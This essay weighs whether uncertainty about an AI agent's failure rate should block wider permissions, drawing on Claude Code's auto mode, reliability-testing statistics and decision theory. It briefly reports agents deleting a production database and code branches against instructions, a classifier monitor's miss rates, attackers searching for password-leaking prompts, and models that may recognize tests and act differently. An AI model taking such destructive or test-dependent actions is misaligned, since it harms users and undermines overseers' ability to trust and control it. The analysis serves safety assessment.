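# Should wide uncertainty about an AI system's failure rate block wider permissions?

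## A high failure rate and an unknown one

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages, sometimes for hours at a time. The people who build and use agents have to decide how much an agent may do before a person reviews its work. They usually have to decide this before they know how often the agent fails.

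Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is an example of a system whose default permissions were widened. Originally, as *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains, the agent by default asked its user to approve every file change and every command. Anthropic then built an "auto mode", in which a second model, a classifier, screens the riskier actions in the user's place, and released it as a preview to a limited group of subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would run in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise.

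One of Anthropic's reasons was that users approved 97% of the requests they saw, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. Another was a test in which the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and slipped one dangerous command into each session. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. These figures don't measure how often auto mode lets harm through in ordinary use. Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of dangerous actions from real sessions. The 17% is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Even a precise miss rate wouldn't be enough to estimate the harm, which also depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous.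 Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Worrying that auto mode fails too often is different from worrying that nobody quite knows how often it fails. It is not obvious that uncertainty about the failure rate gives a reason to refuse wider permissions beyond whatever reason the best guess already gives.

### Two systems with the same expected rate

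A *failure rate* is the share of tasks (or of hours or miles of operation) in which a system does a specified kind of harm or breaks a specified rule. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares two models, GPT-OSS and Gemma, on the same 90 prompts. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time and Gemma practically never, but Gemma failed to refuse 14.14% of the time, much more often than GPT-OSS. Which model is less reliable depends on which kind of failure matters more. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to average success rates for a similar reason, because they lump a formatting slip together with a deleted file.

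A *permission* is anything new that the operators let a system do or reach, such as more users, more tools, more data, or action without human approval. The *expected failure rate* is the average of the possible failure rates, each weighted by how probable it seems. *Wide uncertainty* means that the plausible rates span a large range, often a factor of ten or more.

Now take two systems that are candidates for the same permission. System A fails once in 1,000 tasks, and long experience has established that figure. System B is new. There is a 90% chance that it is a good system that fails once in 10,000 tasks, and a 10% chance that it is a bad one that fails 91 times in 10,000. Its expected failure rate is

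0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0091 = 0.001,

which is once in 1,000, the same as A's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) draws much the same contrast, between a component whose failure frequency engineers infer from a long record of use and a new type of component for which they have only experts' estimates. It adds that strictly known probabilities hardly exist outside dice and coins, so System A is an idealization too.

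The 90% and the 10% are B's *prior*, the probabilities its operators give to the possible failure rates before seeing the evidence. The *posterior* is what those probabilities become afterwards. If B fails on its first task, the probability that it is bad rises from 10% to 91%, because the bad version accounts for 0.00091 of the 0.001 chance of that failure. If B instead completes 500 tasks without a failure, the probability that it is bad falls to about 0.1%. No test result changes the estimate for System A, because its failure rate is already known.

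The two systems should get the same answer if the decision is made once and the losses simply add up. Suppose each failure costs $1,000 and the permission covers 10,000 tasks. Expected failures equal the number of tasks times the expected failure rate, so either system will fail 10 times on average, at a total cost of $10,000. The operator should let both systems work unsupervised if that work is worth $15,000, and neither if it is worth $5,000.

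B's expected number of failures already includes the possibility that B is bad. Of its ten expected failures, 9.1 come from the one-in-ten chance that it is. In Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, an exasperated defender of orthodox decision theory asks, "Why are you double-counting the 'worst' possibilities?" Anyone who wants to treat B more strictly than A has to identify something the average leaves out.

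It does leave things out. The two systems share an average and very little else:

| Over 10,000 tasks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no failure at all | about 1 in 22,000 | about 1 in 3 |
| Chance of 50 failures or more | practically zero | about 1 in 10 |

### What can break the tie

Many failures together can cost more than the same failures would separately. If the operator can pay for 49 failures and goes bankrupt at the fiftieth, A is safe and B carries a one-in-ten chance of ruin. B's risk is higher because ignorance about a shared cause makes separate failures depend on one another, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) pointed out for engineering structures in *Aleatory or epistemic?*. The chance that three given tasks all fail is one in a billion for A and about 75 in a billion for B, since if B's failure rate is high,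 it is high for all three tasks. Insurers know this problem well. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a single upstream fault, Tom's Hardware reports in *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*. Some in the industry think such warnings are overstated and point to the commercial interest that one firm, AIUC, has in specialist AI cover, according to *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* in Insurance Business.

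Some harm cannot be undone. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against instructions, a case Rabanser and colleagues mention, and Anthropic's log of its own agent's misbehavior includes deleting remote branches of code. An operator who refuses a permission today can grant it next month, but cannot always undo what the agent did in the meantime. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called *option value*. Waiting has option value only for B, because nothing the operator learns by next month will change the decision on A. Irreversibility can also favor B over A, though. If a single failure would be fatal, A is almost certain to cause one over 10,000 tasks, while B has a one-in-three chance of completing them all without failing.

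We can learn more about System B before deciding on its permissions. Its failure rate has the same average as System A's but a wider spread around it, a difference economists call a mean-preserving spread. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) examines how such a spread affects a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait. The spread leaves the value of deploying now unchanged. It raises the value of piloting and of waiting, or at least does not lower it, because the firm can still decline if the news is bad. Tewari, who writes from a venture capital firm, is discussing uncertainty about future technology, not failure rates. But the argument applies whenever the payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the unknown quantity and there is a later chance to decline, as is the case with System B.

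The last possibility is that nobody trusts the probabilities, including B's 10%. If it should have been 2%, the expected failure rate is 2.8 in 10,000; if it should have been 30%, the rate is 28 in 10,000. Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is called *ambiguity*, and Ellsberg showed that it affects choices in a way that no set of probabilities can reproduce. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the known urn, whether the winning color is red or black. Probabilities could explain this only if people thought red and black each had less than an even chance in the unknown urn, but the two chances must add up to 100%. It is still disputed whether these people are making a mistake or are entitled to give the worst case extra weight, as precautionary rules do.

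### What testing can and cannot reduce

Engineers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from variation in the world that no amount of data will remove, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from the observer's lack of knowledge and shrinks as knowledge improves (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026, *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*). The only uncertainty about System A is which of its next thousand tasks will fail, and this is aleatory. System B has that uncertainty too, along with epistemic uncertainty about which version it is, which a long enough test ought to resolve.

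A precise-looking failure rate can hide a lot of reducible uncertainty. Li and colleagues calculate a failure probability of 0.27% for a structure whose strength averages 50 and whose load averages 20, with some random variation in each. But those averages are estimates. If the true average strength is 45 and all else stays the same, the failure probability is about 1%, nearly four times as high.

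This division is flawed, however. "Reducible" normally means reducible by more data of the kind one already has, and Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that such data cannot reduce some ignorance. In Young's example, every observation comes from one region, where outcomes are fair coin flips. A hidden fact determines the outcome in a second region, which nobody has sampled. A million more observations from the first region would not reduce the uncertainty about the hidden fact, but one observation from the second would resolve it.

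Suppose that the good and bad versions of System B behave identically in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and differ only when the agent handles live customer data. Then no number of clean sandbox runs will change the 10%. If some tests use live data, the number of tests required is inversely proportional to the share that do, so if only one test in 1,000 does, a few hundred tests teach the operator almost nothing. It therefore helps to distinguish three kinds of uncertainty: chance, ignorance that more of the same testing removes, and ignorance that only a different kind of test removes. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proves that testing can push the probability of a so far unseen failure below a chosen level, but the simplest version of the method assumes that all the inputs come from the same distribution.

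For language-model agents, the border between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is unsettled. *Position* (2025) argues that it shifts with the definitions and the class of models considered, so what looks like chance under one model may look like a correctable error under a better one. For someone deciding on a permission, the useful question is the narrower one of whether any test they could run would change their mind.

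Sometimes the only way to narrow the uncertainty is to grant the permission. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a developer with ten billion miles of simulation, 100 million miles of recorded road data and 10 million miles of road testing. A hazard that turns up once in 100 million miles has about a 90% chance of never appearing in the road tests, and a more than one-in-three chance of being absent from the recorded data too. The developer may reasonably expect the car to be safe, but the error bars still include an unacceptable number of deaths. Only large-scale driving would shrink those error bars, which are themselves the reason not to allow it.

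### Three answers

One answer is to withhold the permission until whoever wants it has shown that serious harm is unlikely. A wide range of plausible failure rates then counts against granting it, even when the average is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. It is better to delay the flight and find the engine sound than to take off and find it faulty. On this view, System A could get a permission that System B does not.

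Another answer is to gather more evidence if the improvement it would bring to the decision outweighs the testing, the delay and any harm done along the way. The range of possible failure rates then matters only so far as obtainable evidence could change the decision. In Tewari's model, a pilot beats plain waiting only when the capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs, however great the uncertainty. Depending on the result of the comparison, this answer can lead to testing B, refusing it the permission, or granting the permission straight away.

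The remaining answer is to widen permissions in steps, with each step conditional on the record of the one before. Koopman and Wagner's scheme for cars includes small pilot fleets and close monitoring of near misses. For coding agents, *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy, from an agent that only suggests code to one that merges and deploys it unattended. Each level above the lowest requires its own evidence, and an agent whose results get worse drops back automatically. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a rule under which an agent may stop asking about a type of action once people approve roughly 95% of such proposals unchanged, but must always ask before doing anything irreversible. The 95% threshold comes from an article by a single practitioner, who did not measure it.

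Developers seem to want limits on coding agents as well as better agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers about granting coding agents more autonomy. In 66% of the responses, they called for more reliable work, which would lower the failure rate. In 59%, they asked for an agent that is bounded, observable or reversible, properties that help when the failure rate turns out to be higher than expected.

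## How much testing it takes to narrow the range

The obvious way to narrow the range of plausible failure rates is to run the system many times and count the failures. Even if it never fails, some uncertainty remains, and a short calculation shows how much.

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each task and that the tasks are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen *n* clean tests can rule out any failure rate that would have made such a run very unlikely. By convention, testers usually rule out the rates that would have given it less than a 5% chance. The highest remaining rate is the 95% *upper bound*, which solves

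(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms turns this into n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A tester therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to claim one below 1 in 10,000. If the system fails once during testing, the tester rules out the rates at which it would have had less than a 5% chance of failing once or not at all. The 3 in the formula then becomes 4.74, so the claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 4,740 tests.

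*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a clean run would have had at most a 5% chance if the failure rate were above the bound. It is not the probability that the rate lies below the bound. Good systems also often fail the test. A system that fails once in 2,000 tasks, half the target rate of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure.

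Tests without failures lower only the upper end of the range. After 3,000 of them, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,100 or 1 in a million. Raising the lower end requires observing failures. Ten failures put the 95% range at roughly half to twice the observed rate, but a system that fails once in 10,000 tasks needs about 100,000 tasks to produce ten.

The top of the range matters most for permissions, especially when a permission covers many tasks. After *n* tests without a failure, the expected number of failures in the next *n* tasks is at most about three. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 test tasks and then releases the system to users who run a million tasks a day cannot rule out 1,000 failures on the first day. This is part of the appeal of staged rollout, which builds confidence in steps.

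### Aircraft and cars

For some systems, 1 in 10,000 is far too lax. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That requirement is reasonable, since it still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the formula above, showing that an airliner meets it would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

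In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour mission in a billion. A single copy that just meets this standard would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

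Engineers who fix faults and extrapolate the trend as failures become rarer still need a lot of testing, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it does less good. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system. When its estimated mean time to failure was 289 units of running time, the testers had run it for 22 times that long. By the time the estimate reached 1,054, they had run it for 70 times the new estimate. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for an experimental program and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

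Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input in use but can process one quickly in a test. If the system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. AI agents share some of this advantage, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But someone still has to decide whether each run went wrong, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than the run itself. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues somewhat more hopefully that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

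The human rate of road deaths is an easier target, but still a hard one. In 2013 the American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation found that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. That figure comes from the same formula, 3 divided by the human rate. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) compared it with the roughly 20 million miles that the driverless car company Waymo had driven by then.

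### Starting from what the assessor already believes

The 3/n formula uses only the test results, but other knowledge can make a large difference. System B's operators started out 90% sure they had the good version, and after 83 clean tasks they can be 95% sure. Without their prior beliefs, the same 83 tasks would show only that the failure rate is probably below 3.6%.

The operators get there so quickly because they assume that a bad version would fail as often as 91 times in 10,000, and they may have no grounds for that. *Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids such assumptions. In the form that Zhao and colleagues apply to driverless cars, the assessor first states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The assessor then chooses a claim to establish, such as that the rate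 is below 1 in 1,000, and finds which of those priors gives the claim the lowest probability after the test results are in.

When the tests are clean, this least favorable prior has just two points. It puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate that the stated belief allows. It puts the other 10% a hair above 1 in 1,000, because a system that only just violates the claim is the hardest kind to catch. After *n* clean tests, the probability of the claim is then

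θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where θ is the prior confidence (0.9), ε is the rate it refers to (1 in 10,000) and p is the rate to rule out (1 in 1,000). Reaching 95% takes about 830 clean tests. That is ten times what System B's operators needed, but far fewer than 3,000.

Weak prior confidence increases the number of tests needed. If θ is 10%, the same claim takes about 5,700 clean tests. At 50% it takes about 3,300, so the ordinary bound roughly suits someone who starts at even odds. For cars, Zhao and colleagues find that 90% confidence in a design 100 times safer than a human driver reduces the required 275 million miles to 69 million, while 10% confidence raises them to 476 million. Fatalities make the conservative method much stricter. In an example with 43 fatalities, it requires 79 billion miles, while the RAND approach requires 5 billion.

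Under this method, clean tests can never support a claim stricter than the failure rate in the assessor's original belief. Also, no single prior is the most cautious for every purpose. Zhao and colleagues show that the most cautious prior for estimating the average failure rate gives overconfident answers about an upper bound, and vice versa.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many tests it takes to be 99% sure that a system will handle its next 46 demands correctly. They first use the uniform prior, a popular shortcut that treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. To see how many more tests caution requires, they repeat the calculation with the worst prior that matches the uniform one only in the total probability it gives to each of three ranges: rates below one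 in a million, rates from there up to a cutoff, and rates above the cutoff.

| Prior | Tests needed, no failures | Tests needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4,602 | 9,229 |
| Worst case, cutoff at 10 in 100,000 | 46,861 | 52,320 |
| Worst case, cutoff at 2 in 100,000 | 39,294 | 59,357 |
| Worst case, cutoff at 1 in 100,000 | 40,440 | 62,567 |

The uniform prior reduces the number of tests needed by about 90%, even though its even spread looks neutral. Most of that spread covers failure rates above 1%, which a few hundred clean tests are enough to dismiss. With the cutoff at 10 in 100,000, the worst-case prior puts all the probability above the cutoff, 99.99% of the total, at a single rate of about 2.4 in 10,000. A system with that failure rate could pass a long test and still pose a risk of failure over the next 46 demands. The two lower ranges start with only 0.01% of the probability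 between them, but after 46,861 clean tests they hold about 11%, which raises the forecast to 99%.

After a failure, the worst prior is one that moves the probability assigned to failure rates below one in a million to a rate of exactly zero, which the failure has ruled out. Only the belief about the middle range still helps, and without it no number of successes would justify any confidence. If that belief's cutoff were above about 2.2 in 10,000, no number of successes after a single failure could justify 99% confidence.

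The tenfold penalty is specific to these very pessimistic starting beliefs. Few people would bother to test critical software they thought 99.99% likely to fail more than once in 10,000 demands. An assessor with good reasons for optimism faces a much smaller penalty, as the 830 tests show.

### When clean tests mislead

All the figures so far depend on each test being an independent sample from the conditions of real use and on the testers noticing every failure. If they notice only half of the failures, they need twice as many tests.

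The assumption most likely to fail unnoticed is that the tests are independent. Suppose a developer runs 30 prompts 100 times each and sees no failures. If failure depends on chance variation between runs, these count as 3,000 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If failure depends entirely on the prompt, they count as only 30, and the bound is about 10%.

Even a slight suspicion that tests are correlated can greatly raise the failure rate an assessor has to allow for. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes an assessor who has seen 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain the tests are independent, they can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 in 100,000. If they think there is a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, that bound rises to 1 in 10.

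This happens because the worst case assigns that 0.35% to perfect correlation, where every test repeats the first. A system that fails on 10% of demands then has a 90% chance of passing all 100,000 tests, whereas a good system that fails independently once in 100,000 demands has only a 37% chance. As the run gets longer, the good system's chance keeps falling while the bad system's stays at 90%, so past a certain point more clean tests lower the assessor's confidence. The effect disappears if the system might be entirely free of faults. A few failures can also help, because the tests then cannot all be copies of one another.

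Perfect correlation is an extreme assumption, and a tester who examines the test cases can often exclude it. But testers also have ordinary reasons to distrust a very long run without failures. Salako and Zhao's companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), mentions tests that are too easy to be representative and faulty checks that miss failures.

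Tests may also differ from real use in ways that are hard to correct for. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Jackson and colleagues point out that the statistical evidence also lapses as soon as the developer changes the code, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can do unlimited harm. Even if failures have been declining, the latest update may have broken the trend, and nobody will know until the next failure.

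Zhao and colleagues calculate how much testing an update could require. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version did. This is because the assessor's 90% confidence in the design applied only to the old version, so the assessor can judge the new one only by comparison with the old.

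Attackers search for inputs that cause failures. Suppose one prompt in a million makes an agent leak a password. A developer who tries 30,000 random prompts has about a 3% chance of finding one. An attacker who tries a million has a 63% chance, and can then reuse the prompt. A bound on the failure rate in ordinary use therefore doesn't bound the rate under attack. It also doesn't cover a model that recognizes tests and behaves differently outside them.

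### Evidence that can replace tests

Under the conservative formula, an assessor who starts out 95% sure that the system meets its goal can claim 95% confidence without running any tests. That claim depends entirely on whether the starting belief is justified, which the formula provides no way to check. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, later turned out to be sound, but new kinds of AI agent have few such precedents.

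Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. They attribute the failures that did occur, including the 737 MAX crashes, to wrong or missing requirements. Aviation engineers establish that software meets its requirements largely by understanding how it works. Engineers mostly can't understand learned models this way, and Bloomfield and Rushby think that random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) give "very low confidence". They recommend adding a separate guard, simple enough to verify, that checks what the model does.

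Jackson and colleagues designed a guard of this kind for cars. The main system has to submit evidence that an action is safe, such as laser readings that show a clear road, and a small monitor checks that evidence. The monitor must be small enough to verify. Engineers needed 25 to 30 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system core with only about 10,000 lines of code.

For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent is an ordinary access control that makes an action impossible. An agent without the credentials for a production database can't delete it, and engineers can confirm that without knowing how often the model would try. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode gives weaker assurance, because it is a learned model with an uncertain miss rate.

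### Which rates are within reach

In practice, how much testing can establish depends largely on how long it takes to check the results. The table is based on the assumption that a person needs ten minutes per task to decide whether the agent did anything wrong.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
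| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 500,000 hours |

A company can afford the testing in the first two rows for almost any product. It can afford the third row for an important product, though perhaps not again after every update. Automated checking would lower the cost of the last row, but the company would still need three million independent tasks that resemble real use, and the checker's own mistakes would matter more as failures became rarer.

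The nuclear industry has set similar targets for software. Salako and Zhao note that the software-based primary protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands. A hardwired backup had the stricter target of one in 10,000.

Testing alone can show before deployment that an agent doesn't often make mistakes on ordinary tasks, but not that it causes a disaster less than once in a million tasks, or that an attacker won't find a way to cause one. If even one such failure would be intolerable, the developer needs a safeguard that works whatever the failure rate is, or has to decide on the permission while the range of possible failure rates is still wide.

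## The case for blocking in decision theory

A developer who has run every affordable test and still faces a wide range of plausible failure rates could use the average rate to decide whether to widen an AI system's permissions. There are four main arguments against doing that: failures may come in clusters, the probabilities used to calculate the average may be unreliable, the possibility of serious harm may call for precaution, and whoever wants a permission may owe other people proof that granting it is safe. Each argument has its own premises and justifies a block only in some cases.

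### Many failures at once

The argument from clusters requires only ordinary expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If Systems A and B do 1,000 tasks each, both should fail once on average. A has about a 1 in 10 million chance of failing at least ten times. B's chance is about 4%, because it has a 10% chance of being the bad version, which fails at least ten times in about 43% of cases.

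If the tenth failure would lose the operator a $1 million contract, that risk adds about $43,000 to the expected cost of giving B the permission, but only about ten cents for A. B's expected damage can also be higher without a sudden threshold. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, so that ten failures do 100 times as much damage as one, B's expected damage is more than four times A's.

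A large enough gain can outweigh the extra $43,000 cost. An operator who would gain $100,000 from the permission should still grant it to B. Testing also quickly reduces the extra cost. After 500 clean tasks, B's chance of ten failures in the next 1,000 is about 1 in 2,000, and the extra cost is about $500.

The best objection is that each further failure often does less harm than the one before. If the first failure loses the contract and later ones add no further loss, the operator should prefer B, which has the better chance of not failing at all. Anyone who wants to block B because its failures cluster therefore has to show that later failures do more harm than earlier ones.

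They also have to show that the operator couldn't stop the cluster partway. An operator who notices every failure immediately and withdraws the permission after the third will not see a tenth. Clusters are dangerous when failures happen simultaneously or go unnoticed. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give reasons to expect such clusters from AI. Many products run on the same few models, so a small defect in one model can appear in all the products that use it, and an attack that works on one model can work on others with a similar design. Kolt et al. expect less severe risks from systems that operate in closed settings with few connections to others. The argument is much weaker for a coding agent confined to one company's test server than for a model update that reaches every customer overnight.

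### Probabilities that nobody trusts

The cluster calculation assumes that B has a 10% chance of being bad, but for a new kind of agent that figure may be little more than a guess. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed axioms of rational choice under which a person always acts as if using a single set of probabilities. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) reply in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that without information any choice of prior probabilities is arbitrary, and that it is more rational to admit this than to pretend to know.

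A person who admits it still needs some way to decide. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility*, provided the most popular one. The decision-maker keeps a whole set *C* of priors, calculates the expected utility of each action under every prior in the set, and judges the action by the lowest result:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

Here *f* is the action, *u* is the utility of its outcome and *E_P* is the average under the prior *P*. The decision-maker picks the action with the highest V. If the set contains only one prior, V is ordinary expected utility.

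Suppose each failure costs $1,000, the permission covers 1,000 tasks and the work is worth $1,500. System A's failures will cost $1,000 on average, so it gets the permission. System B, with a 10% chance of being bad, has the same expected cost and gets it too. But if the operator knows only that B's chance of being bad is between 2% and 30%, the expected cost is between $280 and $2,800. Under the maxmin rule, the operator considers only the $2,800, so B appears to lose $1,300 and the operator refuses. This refusal doesn't depend on whether failures cluster, because each failure adds the same $1,000 to the total loss.

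The decision then depends heavily on where the range ends. In this example, an operator who puts the top of the range at 15% grants the permission, and one who puts it at 16% refuses, though hardly anyone can tell those two probabilities apart for a new system. The set of priors also determines whether the block can ever end. If the top is 30%, 500 clean tasks bring it below 0.5%, and the operator can grant the permission. If the set includes complete certainty that B is bad, no number of clean tasks can end the block, because evidence can't change a probability of 100%.

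Ellsberg proposed a milder rule, based on his observation that many people don't expect the worst but act as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies. The rule takes a weighted average of the expected utility under the best estimate and the lowest expected utility in the set. The more the person trusts the best estimate, the more weight it gets. With a best estimate of 10%, the operator in the example would grant B the permission if that estimate's weight were above about 72%. This avoids the pessimism of maxmin, but someone has to choose the weight.

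### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object that people who follow such rules do things most economists would call absurd. An earlier version of their paper, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), contains worked examples.

One example uses an urn with 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A person can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow", and a winning bet pays $10. The probability of winning is exactly two thirds for red or yellow, but could be anywhere from one third to one for black or yellow. Under the maxmin rule, the bets are worth $6.67 and $3.33 respectively, so the person picks red or yellow.

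Suppose someone offers to reveal, before the person commits, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the choice is between red and black. Black has at least a one-in-three chance, while there may be no red balls at all, so the person now picks black. A person who foresees this switch would, by the maxmin rule, pay up to $3.33 not to hear the news. A person who doesn't foresee it may pay a small fee to keep the red-or-yellow plan open, then abandon it and end up with a bet that was available for free.

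An AI developer could get into the same position. Suppose the 10% chance that System B is bad is well established, so the developer is ready to grant the permission, and a free test becomes available. The developer doesn't know how to interpret the result. The good version may pass 90% of the time and the bad version 10%, or the bad version may recognize the test and pass 90% of the time, while the good version, which doesn't recognize it, passes 10%. Whether B passes or fails, its chance of being bad could then be either 1% or 50%. The worst case is 50%, with an expected cost of $4,600, so under the maxmin rule the developer will refuse the permission whatever the test shows, and a developer who wants the permission granted would rather not run the test.

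Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, answers that the person with the urn wants to avoid losing control of the decision rather than the information itself, because learning the color also hands the decision to a later self with different preferences. Someone who could commit to a plan in advance would never lose by learning more, because one possible plan is to ignore what one learns.

More generally, Siniscalchi argues that a theory of choice can fully have any two of three features, but not all three. The features are allowing every attitude to ambiguity, having people judge each decision only by what may still happen, and guaranteeing that they carry out their original plans. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find the alternatives embarrassing too. If people always stick to their plans, a sunk cost may change what they do. In another version of the urn example, two people face the same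 odds between red and black. The one who has paid $3 to add a prize for yellow bets on red, while the one who found the prize too expensive bets on black.

The two sides share a test of rationality, which is whether a person would stand by a choice after having its consequences explained. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect the person to be embarrassed, and Siniscalchi says he is not. That disagreement may never be resolved, but it matters less for a company than for a person betting on draws from an urn. Before a test, a company can write down which results will lead to which permissions, and give someone else the power to enforce that rule. The objection is therefore mainly a reason to fix the rule before running the test, and it is much more damaging to a company that decides case by case.

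Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute people's dislike of the unknown urn to a habit of avoiding bets with unknown odds. They consider the habit sensible in ordinary life, where the person offering a bet may have rigged it, and a mistake only in experiments where nobody can change the odds. Their criticism is therefore weaker for AI permissions than for urns, because attackers look for the inputs on which an agent fails, and a vendor may choose which test results to show a customer. Even by the critics' standards, it is reasonable to assume something close to the worst when somebody with opposing interests can influence the failure rate or the evidence for it.

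Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that existing theories fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, but proposes that people facing ambiguity should aim for robustness rather than for avoiding ambiguity as such. For an operator, that could mean looking for a form of the permission that has tolerable results at every plausible failure rate. If B may handle only 100 tasks before a review, even the bad version of B will cause about one failure, so the operator hardly needs to know which version B is.

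### The precautionary principle

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, is the best-known statement of the precautionary principle. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, it bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is a modest demand, since governments may still postpone a measure for other reasons, including that it isn't worth its cost. An operator could meet the equivalent demand for AI by keeping backups and limiting what System B can spend.

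Stronger versions would forbid an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when such a strict rule is reasonable. He defended maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is more extreme than the maxmin rule above because it ignores probabilities. Applied to every decision, it would keep people from crossing the street, so Gardiner restricted it using conditions he took from John Rawls. Reliable probabilities must be missing, people must care little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options must have unacceptable outcomes. He also counted only realistically possible outcomes.

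Many permissions do not meet these conditions. Suppose letting an agent edit the only copy of a hospital's patient records would save the staff an hour a week. If nobody knows how often the agent corrupts a file, all the conditions hold, and the hospital should refuse. Now suppose the same agent might shorten the search for a cancer drug by a year. People care a great deal about that gain, so Gardiner's principle no longer applies, even though the uncertainty is just as wide.

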